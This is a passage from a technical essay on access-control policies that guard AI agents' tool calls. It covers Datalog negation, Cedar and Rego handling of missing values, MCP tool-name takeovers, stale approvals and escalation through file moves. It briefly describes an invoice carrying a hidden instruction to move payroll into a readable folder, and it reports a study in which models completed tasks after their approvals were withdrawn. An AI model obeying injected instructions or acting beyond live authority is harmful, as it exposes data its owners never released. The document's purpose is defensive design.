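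Broader emergency powers are riskier. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025) argues that attackers look for accounts with permanent emergency access, and attributes a breach at Microsoft to one. It recommends accounts that have no access until several people approve a request, and then only briefly. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) describes a similar scheme for health records, which issues a signed token, limited in scope and time, once evidence of an emergency is verified. In *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026), only human operators can authorise an emergency override, and agents never hold the credentials for it.

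Human approval brings back the delay, however, since ap4 may find the key at three in the morning. The company could reasonably grant narrow actions that only remove access, such as revoking an exposed key, and leave broader emergency access to people. Even the narrow rule relies on supplied facts, and the monitor will refuse the revocation if nobody has recorded that the repository is public. An emergency rule should therefore depend on as few facts as possible, preferably ones the monitor can check itself. Premise 5 has to be judged separately for each kind of action, because a single answer for the whole monitor would be wrong for some of them.

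### What a policy guarantees as it grows

The emergency rule adds to the policy, and adding definite clauses, like adding facts, cannot remove a permission. In XACML, adding a rule can also remove a permission. If the log policy starts with only the rule that permits everyone, adding the rule about doctors in front of it causes the policy to refuse a doctor it previously permitted.

*Verification of Robust Properties for Access Control Policies* (Gheorghiu, 2026) uses this property to determine what a policy guarantees regardless of later additions. Most verification tools examine a finished policy and have to start again when it changes. In Gheorghiu's method, an extension of a policy P keeps all of P's rules and facts and may add new ones. P supports "φ implies ψ" if every extension of P that supports φ also supports ψ.

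There are infinitely many extensions, but for simple statements it is enough to add φ to P as a temporary fact and try to derive ψ. If the derivation succeeds, it also works in every extension that supports φ, because additions never block a derivation. If it fails, P with φ added is an extension that supports φ but not ψ. Gheorghiu proves a similar reduction to proof search for properties that combine several statements.

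For example, the company may want to know whether putting the file contract9 into q3 will always make it readable by ap1. It will, whatever rules the company adds later, because adding `stored(contract9, q3)` makes `in(contract9, ledger)` derivable through q3, and then `may_read(ap1, contract9)`. If outsiders can put files in q3, the company may not want this guarantee, since they can always put text where its agent can read it.

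The method also handles decisions that nobody has made yet. Suppose a conference will appoint Alice, Bob or Carol as its chair. A consequence that follows from all three possible appointments is guaranteed before anyone chooses. If Dave later becomes a candidate, only his appointment needs checking.

Prohibitions are harder to guarantee. The current rules do not let ap1 read payroll, but adding `stored(payroll, ledger)` would. Gheorghiu therefore takes "not φ" to mean something much stronger, that any extension of the policy that supports φ makes every statement derivable. He calls this state policy corruption. Maya's company has no such guarantee about payroll, because adding `may_read(ap1, payroll)` to its policy makes nothing else derivable. Gheorghiu's conference program derives `violation` when someone with a conflict of interest may review a paper, but it would need another clause to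 turn that violation into corruption. Such a clause belongs only in the copy used for verification, because in a live monitor the first violation would make every permission derivable.

No implementation of the method exists yet, though Gheorghiu suggests building one in an existing logic programming system. The method also does not cover permissions that can be used up, such as a token that works once. Its main limit is that it assumes nobody ever withdraws a rule or a fact. When Maya leaves finance and someone deletes `member(maya, finance)`, the guarantee about contract9 no longer holds.

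## Exceptions, revocations and deny rules: where a missing fact grants access

Suppose Maya's company disputes invoice7 with the supplier, and its lawyers order that nobody read the invoice until the dispute ends. Definite clauses can only grant permissions, so the company writes the exception as a negated condition. Such an order can cover one document or a whole folder.

```
sealed(D) :- seal_order(D).
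sealed(D) :- seal_order(F), in(D, F).
may_read(A, D) :- acts_for(A, U), member(U, G), reads(G, F), in(D, F),
                  not sealed(D).
```

Once someone records `seal_order(invoice7)`, the engine derives `sealed(invoice7)`, the last condition of the reading rule fails, and the monitor refuses the call. But if the lawyers announce the order by email and nobody records it, the engine finds no proof that invoice7 is sealed, treats `not sealed(invoice7)` as true, and derives ap1's permission from the same five facts as before. ap1 can then read the invoice because a fact is missing, which could never happen under the original three rules.

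### Evaluating negation layer by layer

The engine must work out everything that is sealed before it tests whether something is not sealed. Suppose the lawyers seal the whole ledger and the engine applies all the rules together. Step 1 gives `in(q3, ledger)`. In step 2, that statement yields both `sealed(q3)` and `may_read(ap1, q3)`, because `sealed(q3)` had not been derived when the step began. An engine that keeps its earlier conclusions then lets ap1 read a sealed folder.

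Stratified negation prevents this by sorting the relations into numbered layers. A rule's conclusion must be in the same layer as its positive conditions or a higher one, and in a higher layer than its negated conditions. Here `in`, `sealed` and the supplied facts can share layer 1, while `may_read` must be in layer 2. The engine applies the layer 1 rules until they derive nothing new, then starts layer 2. By then the list of sealed documents is complete and can no longer change. The rules within each layer therefore behave like definite clauses, so each layer has exactly one result, and so does the whole policy. The rules that let ap1 edit a file if ap2 may not, and ap2 edit it if ap1 may not, cannot be layered this way, because each permission would have to be in a higher layer than the other.

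*SecPAL* (Becker, Fournet and Gordon, 2006) describes an authorisation language with a simple two-layer version of this. Its rules may be recursive but contain no negation. Negation appears only in the final query, which the engine answers after the recursion has finished. In one example, a bank manager may authorise a payment if the same manager did not initiate it. If the record of the initiation were lost, the same manager could do both. To make this less likely, the program that guards payments records each initiation itself when it permits it.

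Stratification guarantees that a policy has a single answer, but as the unrecorded seal shows, a single answer can still be a mistaken grant.

### Counting the negations

A reader can find the dangerous facts in a stratified policy by counting. Choose a kind of fact, trace every path from it through the rules to the final permission, and count the negations on each path. A deny rule adds one, because its refusal overrides a permission. Written out, the override is itself a negated condition:

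```
permit(C) :- allow(C), not deny(C).
```

Becker and colleagues express the same idea with a query that succeeds if "x can read f" is derivable and "x cannot read f" is not.

If every path has an even number of negations, including zero, a missing fact of that kind can only cause refusals. If any path has an odd number, a missing fact may grant access. This is because adding a fact can only add conclusions to rules that use it positively. A rule that negates one of those conclusions can then only lose conclusions, and a second negation reverses the effect again. Recursion doesn't change this, because stratification keeps negation out of every loop, so repeating a loop adds nothing to the count.

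In the new reading rule, `seal_order` has a count of one, while `acts_for`, `member` and `reads` have zero. The fact `stored` has two paths to `may_read`. One goes through `in` with no negation, and the other goes through `in` and `sealed` with one. Leaving the index incomplete was safe until somebody added the exception, but now a missing `stored` fact can grant access. Suppose the bookkeeper files invoice7 in q3 and also in a folder called dispute, which is outside the ledger. While nothing is sealed, ap1 can't read the invoice if the index lacks `stored(invoice7, q3)`. Once the lawyers seal the dispute folder, ap1 should no longer be able to read the invoice, but it still can if the index lacks `stored(invoice7, dispute)`.

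The test can raise a false alarm, for instance when another rule grants the same permission whether or not the document is sealed, so that missing the fact that it is sealed changes nothing. But a policy whose paths are all even is safe when facts are missing, as long as the engine treats a missing fact as false.

### Three deny rules

The rules below deny a protected call that lacks approval, an external email that combines untrusted influence with secret data, and a call that uses a revoked credential. The first two are examples from Palumbo and colleagues, in slightly different notation.

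```
deny(C) :- protected_call(C), not has_approval(C).
deny(C) :- external_send(C), tainted(C), has_secret(C).
deny(C) :- uses(C, K), revoked(K).
```

Suppose some other rule would allow the call, and one fact is missing.

| Missing fact | Negations on the path | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The approval | 2 (the "not" and the override) | refuse |
| The "protected" label | 1 (the override) | permit |
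| The taint label | 1 (the override) | permit |
| The revocation | 1 (the override) | permit |

The approval rule refuses a call to a protected function if no approval is recorded. But if the company adds a payment function and nobody labels it as protected, an agent can call it without approval.

The people and programs that supply the facts can also use the count to decide which mistake to prefer. For `stored` in the original rules, a surplus fact is dangerous, as when someone wrongly placed payroll in the ledger. For taint, a missing fact is dangerous, because FORGE passes the taint label along recorded dependencies between events, and a missing dependency can hide the taint. Palumbo and colleagues therefore record every dependency that may exist. They accept that surplus dependencies can block more calls than necessary, because missing ones would hide part of what happened from the policy.

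### A policy that starts by permitting everything

*Policy Walkthrough*, a published demonstration for an airline-booking agent, translates a short English policy into nine clauses of Datalog. Clause C1 authorises every action. According to the walkthrough, the monitor would otherwise block tools the policy never mentions, such as the one that looks up a reservation.

C1 makes the policy open. Four of the other clauses allow particular actions, such as cancelling an insured booking, that C1 already allows, so deleting them would change no verdict. Only the four deny clauses provide protection.

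One of these, C4, refuses to cancel an uninsured booking unless the customer is a gold member. The membership level is behind two negations, so if the lookup returns no level, the monitor refuses. C8 refuses to change a basic economy booking if the customer is a regular member, which puts the same fact behind a single negation. If the lookup returns the cabin but no membership level, C8 does not apply. C9 is meant to catch changes made without a lookup, but it tests only whether the lookup returned a cabin, so it does not apply either, and C1 authorises the change.

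The walkthrough's table of test results omits flight changes with an unknown membership level and a known cabin, although the walkthrough presents the table as covering every combination of attributes. The only row for a flight change with an unknown membership level also has an unknown cabin.

The English policy says that only silver or gold members may change basic economy bookings. A deny rule closer to that sentence would close the gap:

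```
deny(C) :- changes_flight(C), cabin(C, basic_economy),
           not level(C, silver), not level(C, gold).
```

It gives the same verdict as C8 for all three membership levels and refuses when the level is missing. The cabin still has a count of one, but C9 covers that.

### Withholding an attribute on purpose

The gaps so far have been accidental, but a requester that supplies some of the facts can create one deliberately. Crampton and Morisset (2012), in *PTaCL*, call this an attribute-hiding attack and believe they were the first to identify it. In their example, company A lets its staff read a confidential resource unless they also work for its competitor, B. Someone who works for both can get access by leaving out the second employer, because the request is then identical to one from an employee who works only for A.

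Company A could require every request for a confidential resource to list an employer. This would catch requests that list no employer, but not requests that list only A.

PTaCL, Crampton and Morisset's policy language, distinguishes a missing attribute from one that has a different value. When a condition depends on a missing attribute, the engine evaluates the policy both as if the condition held and as if it didn't, and the monitor permits the call only if every result permits it. They prove that hiding an attribute then gains nothing, provided that whoever supplies the attributes returns either all the values of an attribute or none. Under that premise, conditions may use "and", "or" and "not", but the policy author may not mark an attribute as optional, because the engine would then treat a missing attribute as a mismatch.

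If a requester can hide one employer and reveal the other, a weaker guarantee still holds, but only for a narrower policy language. In that language, conditions cannot contain "not", and the author can combine policies only by conjunction and refusal by default. This excludes the usual way of letting denials override permissions.

Griesmayer and Morisset (2013), in *Automated Certification of Authorisation Policy Resistance*, built a tool that searches for attacks of this kind, where the policy permits a request but not a fuller version of it. The tool can also search for a proof that no such pair of requests exists. Any answer it gives is correct, but it may find neither a pair nor a proof.

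Their example is an organisation sponsored by Austria and France, in which nobody may review a document submitted by a compatriot. For an Austrian's document, one policy refuses Austrians and admits everyone else, while another admits only the French. The two policies agree about anyone with one recorded nationality. The first policy refuses a reviewer who has both, but that reviewer can get in by hiding the Austrian nationality. The second policy admits the same reviewer with both nationalities declared. It passes the tool's test because hiding gains nothing, but it lets someone review a compatriot's document. Removing a negation can therefore make a policy resistant to withheld facts and also change what the policy means.

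A monitor can also compute what the decision would be if the request had more attributes. *On missing attributes in access control* (Crampton, Morisset and Zannone, 2015) evaluates a policy over every request that adding attributes could produce, which can be an enormous number. With 206 possible nationalities and one on record, there are 2²⁰⁵ such requests, but only 21,116 if nobody can hold more than three nationalities. Knowing a little about which combinations are possible therefore makes the check practical.

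### What engines do when a value is missing

The counting test assumes that a missing fact makes a condition false. In a language whose rules read values from a request, a missing value may instead cause an error, and the verdict then depends on how the engine handles the failed rule.

Cedar, the language behind AWS's gateway for agents, skips any rule that fails with an error. One Cloud Please's *Cedar* (2023) gives an example with two rules. One permits all connections, and the other forbids connections to the administrators' endpoint unless the value `viaAdminNetwork` is true. The application supplies that value only for calls from the administrators' network. For any other call, the forbidding rule fails because the value is missing. Cedar ignores the rule and returns a decision to allow, along with an error message, so an outsider reaches the endpoint.

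The counting test would have predicted a refusal, because the network value is behind two negations, the "unless" and the override. But the error removes the whole rule, including both negations.

This is still Cedar's documented behaviour. Its security guide states that the engine ignores a policy that causes an error. Skipping is the only error-handling mode in the source code of version 4.11.0, where Cedar's developers note that they debated others. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes the same rule. Skipping prevents one faulty rule from blocking every call, and it is safe when the faulty rule only grants permissions. But in another case from One Cloud Please, a misspelled attribute in a permitting rule locks out the emergency account when the main site is unavailable. The engine normally doesn't evaluate the misspelled part, so the mistake can go unnoticed until the emergency.

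A policy author can avoid the endpoint problem by testing whether `viaAdminNetwork` exists before reading it. The rule then evaluates without an error and forbids the connection. Cedar's validator can find where this test is missing if the company has written a schema that lists which attributes are optional. According to Cedar's guide, policies that pass validation do not cause runtime errors as long as the application sends requests and entities that fit the schema. The application can also refuse any call whose response contains an error, but then a broken rule can block legitimate calls.

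Strands Agents' *Cedar Authorization* applies Cedar to agents' tool calls and refuses every call if it cannot establish the user's identity. But a rule that forbids a tool to certain roles could still fail if the session has no role, and Cedar would skip the rule unless the application checks for errors.

Rego, the language of the Open Policy Agent, handles missing values more like Datalog does. A reference to a missing value is undefined, and a rule with an undefined condition yields nothing. A deny rule that tests `input.revoked` therefore has no effect when that value is missing. `not` turns undefined into true, so a deny rule that tests `not input.approved` leads to a refusal when the approval is missing. If the rule tests `input.approved == false` instead, which looks equivalent, the condition is undefined and the rule produces no refusal. By default, most errors in built-in functions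 also produce an undefined result, so a deny rule that fails to parse a date can fail silently unless strict error handling is turned on.

In XACML, if an optional attribute is missing, the engine receives an empty set of values. A missing required attribute makes the rule Indeterminate, as in ACAL. If that rule is a deny rule, the usual deny-overrides method cannot return a plain Permit. Griesmayer and Morisset point out that the standard lets whoever builds the enforcing program decide how to handle an inconclusive decision, so the program could refuse the call or let it through.

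The following table assumes that another rule permits the call and that denials override permissions.

| Engine | "Deny if revoked", status missing | "Deny unless approved", approval missing |
|---|---|---|
| Datalog with stratified negation | permit | refuse |
| Rego | permit | refuse with `not`, permit with `== false` |
| Cedar, without an existence test | permit | permit |
| XACML, attribute optional | permit | refuse |
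| XACML, attribute required | Indeterminate | Indeterminate |

### Replacing revocation lists with short-lived credentials

A revocation list adds facts that take permissions away, so any statement not revoked there remains valid. Becker and colleagues give the example of a student, Alice, who drops out before her university's statement about her expires. SecPAL removes revoked statements before it evaluates a query. This step uses one negation, because a statement is kept only if no revocation of it is found. If the revocation never arrives, Alice keeps her student discount. Becker and colleagues also prohibit revoking a revocation, because that could bring back the circular negations that stratification excludes.

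An expiry date limits how long a missing revocation can wrongly grant access. The university can state that Alice is a student until a certain date, and a shop can check that the date has not passed. The shop can also set its own limit, for instance by rejecting statements that expire more than a year from now.

The company could issue agents credentials that last an hour and renew them while the agents still need them. The monitor checks the signed expiry time and supplies `current(K)` for each credential K that has not expired. The rules require `current(K)` where they previously required `not revoked(K)`. A renewal that fails to arrive now causes a refusal, since `current` has a count of zero.

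With hourly renewal, an agent whose credential should end just after a renewal can keep using it for almost an hour. Shorter lifetimes reduce this delay but increase traffic. For 500 agents, renewing hourly means 12,000 renewals a day, and renewing every five minutes means 144,000. If the issuing service fails, every agent loses access within one lifetime, including any agent halfway through a migration. The monitor also needs a correct clock, because a slow one would keep accepting expired credentials.

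The company can combine the two by letting short-lived credentials expire in ordinary cases and using a revocation list for emergencies. If a revocation is missing from the list, the credential then grants access only until it expires. Alternatively, the company can use only the list and declare it complete, if one office can vouch that it is.

### Requiring values and changing the default label

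When an attribute is required, a missing value causes a visible failure instead of going unnoticed. If the airline's monitor refused every change for which the lookup lacked a cabin or a membership level, C8 would be harmless as written. The requirement has to cover every value with an odd count, and C9 shows how easily an author can check one field and overlook the one next to it. Requiring attributes also forces requesters to disclose more about themselves, and it still doesn't catch partial answers.

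For labels such as "protected", the company can reverse the default and record which operations are harmless:

```
deny(C) :- tool_call(C), not harmless(C), not has_approval(C).
```

Both `harmless` and `has_approval` now have a count of two, so a new payment function needs approval until somebody classifies it. The monitor creates `tool_call` itself for each call, so that fact cannot go missing unless the call bypasses the monitor. But if the company's tools offer 200 operations and 12 need approval, staff must now maintain 188 labels instead of 12. Each label they forget interrupts somebody's work. Staff who are tired of interruptions may label operations as harmless without looking closely, and a false "harmless" label grants access.

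The same reversal works for taint if the monitor treats every source as untrusted until someone lists it as trusted. An agent that has read a harmless but unlisted web page could not then email confidential figures to the auditor.

### Recording the negative fact

The company could also have its lawyers confirm that a document is not under seal. The reading rule would then end with `cleared(D)` instead of `not sealed(D)`, and would be a definite clause again. Lithium similarly requires a proof of each negated condition. The new fact has to mean the same as the old condition, so `cleared(invoice7)` should mean that no order covers the invoice. In the same way, the reviewers' policy needed a record that someone is not Austrian, and a record that they are French was not enough.

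Reiter's observation that negative facts usually outnumber positive ones applies here. If q3 holds 1,000 invoices and the lawyers have sealed one, they now have to maintain 999 clearances instead of one sealing order. Until the lawyers clear it, each new invoice is unreadable, even to the bookkeeper's agent that is supposed to pay it.

Clearances also go out of date. Suppose the lawyers cleared invoice7 in March and seal it in May. Someone then has to delete `cleared(invoice7)`, and if the lawyers' email goes unread, ap1 can still open the invoice, just as it could under the original exception. Requiring clearance protects documents that nobody has reviewed, but not documents sealed after review. If each clearance expired after a week, an overlooked seal could leave invoice7 open for at most seven days, but the lawyers would have to renew 999 clearances every week.

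## New tools, changed names and outdated facts

Refusing by default is safe only if every supplied fact is true at the time of the check and every name identifies the right thing. A company can ensure this for a fixed set of files and tools. But ap1 uses tools that outside suppliers maintain, works on files that other people rename, and moves files itself. Some of the resulting errors only block useful work, but others allow a call that the company would have refused.

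### Tools added after the rules

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, in which a program called a server offers tools and the agent's application requests a list of them. Under the current revision, described in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), that list may change over time. Servers that support change notices are advised, but not required, to send one when the list changes, and only applications that have subscribed receive it. Applications may also reuse a stored list. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) describes the time limit on a stored list as a hint, because the server may change its tools sooner. It also allows an application to keep using an expired list if it cannot fetch a new one.

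The current revision makes review easier because, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), tool lists no longer vary from one connection to the next. An administrator who connects with ap1's credentials should therefore see the tools that ap1 would see at that moment.

Suppose Maya's company lists the tools each department may use, along with the server S that offers them:

```
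may_call(A, S, T) :- acts_for(A, U), member(U, G), uses(G, S, T).
```

The facts include `uses(finance, docs, read_file)`. The `docs` server later adds a tool called `share_link`, which publishes a file at a web address. No fact mentions this tool, so the monitor refuses to let ap1 call it. If the server had instead renamed `read_file` to `read_document`, the monitor would refuse that call too, and Maya would get no summary until somebody updated the facts.

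Keeping such a list takes work, and each of these shortcuts would admit `share_link`:

```
may_call(A, S, T) :- agent(A), trusted(S), offers(S, T).       wildcard
may_call(A, S, T) :- agent(A), read_only(S, T).                server's own label
permit(A, S, T) :- asks(A, S, T), not banned(S, T).            ban list
```

The ban list fails because nobody could have banned a tool that did not exist yet. The wildcard and the label rule are definite clauses, so a missing fact cannot create a permission, but the server can supply a fact that does. With the wildcard, adding a tool is enough, so the administrator has in effect approved every tool the server's operator will ever offer.

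The label rule relies on annotations in the Model Context Protocol. These are hints about whether a tool only reads, whether its changes may be destructive, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether it reaches outside systems. If the hints are missing, the application should assume the worst. A false hint is more dangerous than a missing one. In a March 2026 blog post, the protocol's maintainers warn that a server can label a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway. Applications often use this hint to decide whether to skip a confirmation. The specification requires them to distrust annotations from untrusted servers, but the maintainers say most applications treat a server as trusted because the user chose to install it.

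Relying on annotations also causes unnecessary refusals when they are missing. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found that safety annotations were missing 17.3 percentage points more often in a random draw of servers than in a curated one. The company's staff could instead review each tool and record `read_only` themselves. This would stop a server from creating a permission by labelling its own tool, but the staff's label would be reliable only until the tool changed.

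### One thing with two names, and one name for two things

Suppose Maya has a shortcut called `latest_invoice` that points to invoice7. If the facts mention only invoice7, the monitor wrongly but safely refuses to let ap1 open the shortcut, even though ap1 may read the file itself. But suppose the index also lists `stored(latest_invoice, q3)`, and the lawyers seal invoice7. When the monitor checks the exception for sealed files, it finds no seal on `latest_invoice` and lets ap1 read the sealed invoice. The web addresses spelled with `/../` caused the same problem. The monitor can prevent it by replacing every file name in the facts and the call with the file's permanent identifier before evaluating the rules.

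Tool names need similar care because the protocol calls for them to be unique only within one server. If two servers each offer a tool called `search`, a rule that permits `search` without naming the server permits both. The specification suggests adding a server identifier but warns against using the name a server gives itself, since another server may use the same one. The company therefore has to assign the name `docs` itself and tie it to a particular server.

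The current revision also removed sessions, so a server that keeps a shopping basket or an open transaction between calls gives the model a handle, such as `bsk_a1b2c3`, to pass back as an ordinary argument. The specification calls this handle "a name, not a capability" and advises servers that authenticate their callers to check the caller's authority on every call. If a rule lets ap1 edit only its own baskets, the monitor needs a trusted record of who owns the basket behind each handle, because the model could supply a handle to somebody else's basket.

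A more serious problem arises when a different tool takes over an existing name. Suppose the operator of `docs` replaces the program behind `read_file` with one that also sends every file to an outside address. The rule that permits `read_file` still applies, and a ban list would not help because it would not contain the name.

| Change | Rules list what is permitted | Rules list what is forbidden |
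|---|---|---|
| A server adds a tool | refuse | permit |
| A permitted or forbidden thing gets a second name | refuse under the new name | permit under the new name |
| A harmful tool takes over a harmless tool's name | permit | permit |

Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, looked for such changes in the protocol's public registry, which held 21,643 servers in August 2026. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 370 had moved to a different host but kept their registered name. Kraishan considers most of these moves routine, but neither the registry nor an installed application can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The registry also keeps no versions of the tool definitions, so it cannot show when a tool's behaviour changes.

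Estimates of how often servers change their descriptions depend on which servers are counted and for how long. In Kraishan's data, 36% of the servers with several versions had changed their description, which is about 15% of the whole registry over eleven months. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* cites a study by Bharti that followed 19,099 servers and found that 8.6% changed theirs. The two results are compatible because Bharti's study lasted only 89 days. Rechecking only the servers that have changed before would be risky, since *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) found that this leaves too many outdated descriptions unexamined.

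The company can turn this kind of name reuse into a refusal by recording a fingerprint, a short code computed from the tool's definition and its server's address, when staff review the tool:

```
may_call(A, S, T) :- acts_for(A, U), member(U, G), uses(G, S, T),
                     reviewed(S, T, H), fingerprint(S, T, H).
```

H must be the same in the last two conditions. If the definition or the address changes, the monitor computes a different fingerprint, the rule no longer applies, and ap1 has to wait for another review. Kraishan similarly recommends that the application remember each server's host and the exact contents of its software package, and alert the user if either changes.

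A fingerprint of a tool's definition cannot reveal a change in the program behind it. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly tested 59 real tools over eleven weeks and found that seven gave different responses though their version numbers stayed the same. Their system records a tool's answers to a set of test calls when the company first admits the tool. The system later secretly repeats a random selection of these calls and rejects the tool if the answers differ too much. In an experiment with an agent whose tools had been swapped, this reduced the tasks affected from 15 to 9 out of 16. The altered `read_file` would still pass if it returned the correct text while copying every file elsewhere. Only restricting where the tool can send data would stop that.

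### Facts that are no longer true

A fact such as `member(maya, finance)` can become false even if the rules and names stay the same, and it keeps granting access until somebody deletes it. Designers of agents seem to have given such deletions little attention. *Always-On Agents* found many mechanisms for granting and checking permissions, but almost none for revoking them during operation or letting them expire.

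After the deletion, the engine also has to withdraw the conclusions it drew from the fact. An engine that only adds statements would keep `may_read(ap1, invoice7)` in its stored results. An engine that removes a conclusion only when no rule supports it will miss conclusions that support each other. Suppose a, one of the two folders in the earlier faulty loop, had also been stored in the ledger, and someone takes it out. `in(a, ledger)` and `in(b, ledger)` would both remain because they still support each other. Recomputing the least model from the remaining facts removes them.

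If nobody deletes the fact, an expiry time limits how long the mistake lasts, but a fast agent can still make many calls before then. An agent that makes ten calls a second under a permission that lasts five minutes can make up to 3,000 calls after the permission should have ended. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) cites an analysis by Parakhin that recommends a limit on the number of calls between checks. With a limit of 20, at most 20 calls can rely on the old permission, however fast the agent works.

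A system that checks permissions only when a workflow starts misses any later change. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* therefore favours checking them at each access, although a revocation can then stop a workflow halfway, as happened to ap3's migration.

### Between the check and the effect

Even a correct decision can be out of date by the time the call takes effect. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. An agent can create one by reading something and then acting as though it had not changed. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 AgentDojo tasks that needed at least two tool calls and judged that 56 could have such a gap. Fusing pairs of calls into single tools cut the average interval from about 1.8 seconds to 0.08. But their automatic detector found at most a quarter of the vulnerable tasks, partly because it used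 only the tool descriptions, not the user's request. The gap can also occur within a single step. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) studies web pages that change after a browser agent has chosen where to click but before the click lands.

Approvals can also become outdated. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 published security advisories about three agent products. In 12 cases, the approval had never covered what the agent did. In the other five, the approval had covered the action, but something it depended on, such as the contents of an approved script, changed before the agent acted.

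One of Santos-Grueiro's examples shows how a rule can combine approvals wrongly. An owner gives approval 3 for version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket moves on to version 8, and the owner gives approval 4 for the new version but then revokes it. Approval 3 is still live, but covers the wrong version. These two rules treat the case differently:

```
may_update(D) :- live(P), given_at(Q, D, V), version(D, V).      loose
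may_update(D) :- live(P), given_at(P, D, V), version(D, V).      strict
```

The loose rule permits the update because P can be approval 3 while Q is approval 4. Every fact it uses is true, but no live approval covers version 8. The strict rule requires the same approval to be live and to match the current version, so it does not permit the update.

The strict rule can still fail if the ticket changes after the monitor evaluates the rule but before the update. Santos-Grueiro proposes that the service making the change check the authority in the same indivisible operation. If another service keeps the approvals, that service issues a short-lived, single-use reservation for the exact change. In a coding test, a publishing service that did not recheck the approval applied all 12 releases whose approval had been withdrawn, while a service with the added check applied none. After 11 of those withdrawals,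 the agents instead published to a staging site, which the instructions named as a fallback and which they had separate permission to use.

Models did not reliably notice the withdrawals without being told. Santos-Grueiro tested five models whose prompts stated the authorisation rule. When nobody notified them of a change, all five usually completed their tasks with unauthorised effects, even when one of their reading tools could have revealed the change. Timely notices prevented nearly all such effects for GPT, Fable and Sonnet, but fewer for Qwen and Gemma.

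A permission check can also rely on an outdated fact when two agents act at once. In an example from *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026), a team has spent 9 of its 10 credits. Two agents each ask to spend one more, both checks find 9 credits spent and allow the request, and the total reaches 11. Human review makes this more likely, because other agents can spend the budget while someone considers a request. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) recommends checking the remaining amount and reserving part of it in a single step, so that two agents cannot both claim the last credit.

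A safeguard that takes less work is to number the states of the company's authority records. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), each decision carries the number that was current when the system made it, and the system rejects the decision if that number has since changed. The system can then evaluate the call again in full. It also has to compare the numbers and perform the write in a single step, since *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) points out that an earlier check can miss a change that arrives before the write.

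### Permissions an agent creates by acting

Suppose every fact is true, every name is right, and no gap separates the check from the effect. ap1 can still gain access that the company never meant to give it. The finance department organises the ledger, so the company lets its agents put files there:

```
may_move(A, D, F) :- acts_for(A, U), member(U, G), organises(G, F), file(D).
```

The payroll file is in the human resources folder, where ap1 cannot read it, but this rule lets ap1 move it into the ledger and read it there. An invoice could contain a hidden instruction to take these two steps. The monitor would permit both, and an administrator who had checked ap1's reading permissions that morning would have found nothing wrong.

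The company therefore has to examine every state that permitted actions can lead to. Dougherty, Fisler and Krishnamurthi, in *Specifying and Reasoning about Dynamic Access-Control Policies* (2006), developed a method for policies written in Datalog. They model the policy's environment as a set of states, each with its own facts, connected by events. Some events, such as moving a file, need permission, and the method removes those the policy refuses. It keeps events that happen regardless of the policy, such as a deadline passing or a server adding a tool. The analyst can then check whether the policy lets ap1 read payroll in any state the system can still reach.

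Their main example is a conference where reviewers may see a paper's scores once they have submitted a review. One policy checks only that the reviewer was assigned to the paper, so the reviewer can still see the scores if the organisers later discover a conflict of interest. Another policy prevents this by checking for conflicts both when the reviewer submits the review and when the reviewer asks for the scores. But the check is a negated condition, which holds whenever no conflict is recorded, so a reviewer with an unrecorded conflict can still see the scores.

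Dougherty and colleagues prove that, for a fixed question and a finite set of states, the analysis takes time polynomial in the number of states and names. But the number of states can be enormous. If agents can move twenty files freely among five folders, there are 5²⁰ possible arrangements, about 95 trillion.

Definite clauses allow a shortcut. The company can make a copy of the policy for analysis and add a rule that treats every permitted move as though it had happened:

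```
stored(D, F) :- may_move(A, D, F).
```

The least model of this copy contains every location and every reading permission that any sequence of moves could produce. Real moves also take a file out of its old folder, but under Horn rules removing a fact never adds a permission, so ignoring the removals cannot hide a dangerous one. In the example, the engine derives `stored(payroll, ledger)` and then `may_read(ap1, payroll)` without listing any of the 95 trillion arrangements. The shortcut can give false alarms, for instance if a rule requires a file to be in two folders at once but real moves always take it out of one of them. It also fails for policies with exceptions, where removing a fact can create a permission.

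### When no algorithm can answer

Both methods assume a fixed set of names, but agents also create files and start other agents. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) model systems that can create new things, using a table of permissions with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing they might access, and a list of rights in every cell. Commands check for certain rights and then add or delete rights, rows or columns. One command might create a file and make its creator the owner, and another might let the owner give somebody else the right to read it.

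Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman define the safety problem as whether someone can acquire a particular right to a particular thing, and prove that no algorithm can answer it for every such system. They show that the commands can simulate any computer program, using the table as memory, so that a right leaks exactly when the program halts. The problem remains undecidable even if deletions are forbidden, according to Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*. If a system could not create anything, it would have only finitely many possible tables, and a computer could in principle check them all.

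The theorem does not rule out analysing a particular policy. Harrison and colleagues give an algorithm for systems in which each command makes only one change, but concede that such systems are not very realistic. Even their example of creating a file needs two changes, one to add the file and one to record its owner.

For definite clauses, the company can avoid the problem by accepting more false alarms. It can analyze a copy of the policy in which a single placeholder name stands for every file that agents might create. This keeps the number of names finite, and no real permission disappears, because merging names can only make more conditions match. If the analysis finds no way for ap1 to read payroll, there is none. If it finds one, somebody has to check whether it is real, because the analysis may have combined facts about two different new files.

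In ap1's case the path is real, and the company could try to close it by adding `may_read(A, D)` to the conditions for moving a file. That would stop ap1 from moving payroll, but a human resources agent that may read payroll and put files in the ledger could still move it there, and ap1 could then read it. The analysis therefore has to include what every agent and person can do. Alternatively, the company could make reading depend on a label such as `class(D, accounts)` that stays with the file when it moves and that no agent's tools can change. Moving payroll would then give nobody new access, though someone would have to label each new file before an agent could read it.

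## Facts asserted by other parties, and delegated permissions

Under rules that only grant permissions, a missing fact cannot give anyone access, but a single false fact can give access to a whole folder. A company therefore has to decide which source to trust for each kind of fact. The human resources office (HR) knows who works in finance, the file index lists where each invoice is, and Maya knows what she asked ap1 to do. The supplier who wrote invoice7 should not be trusted as a source for any of these facts.

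### Statements with a speaker

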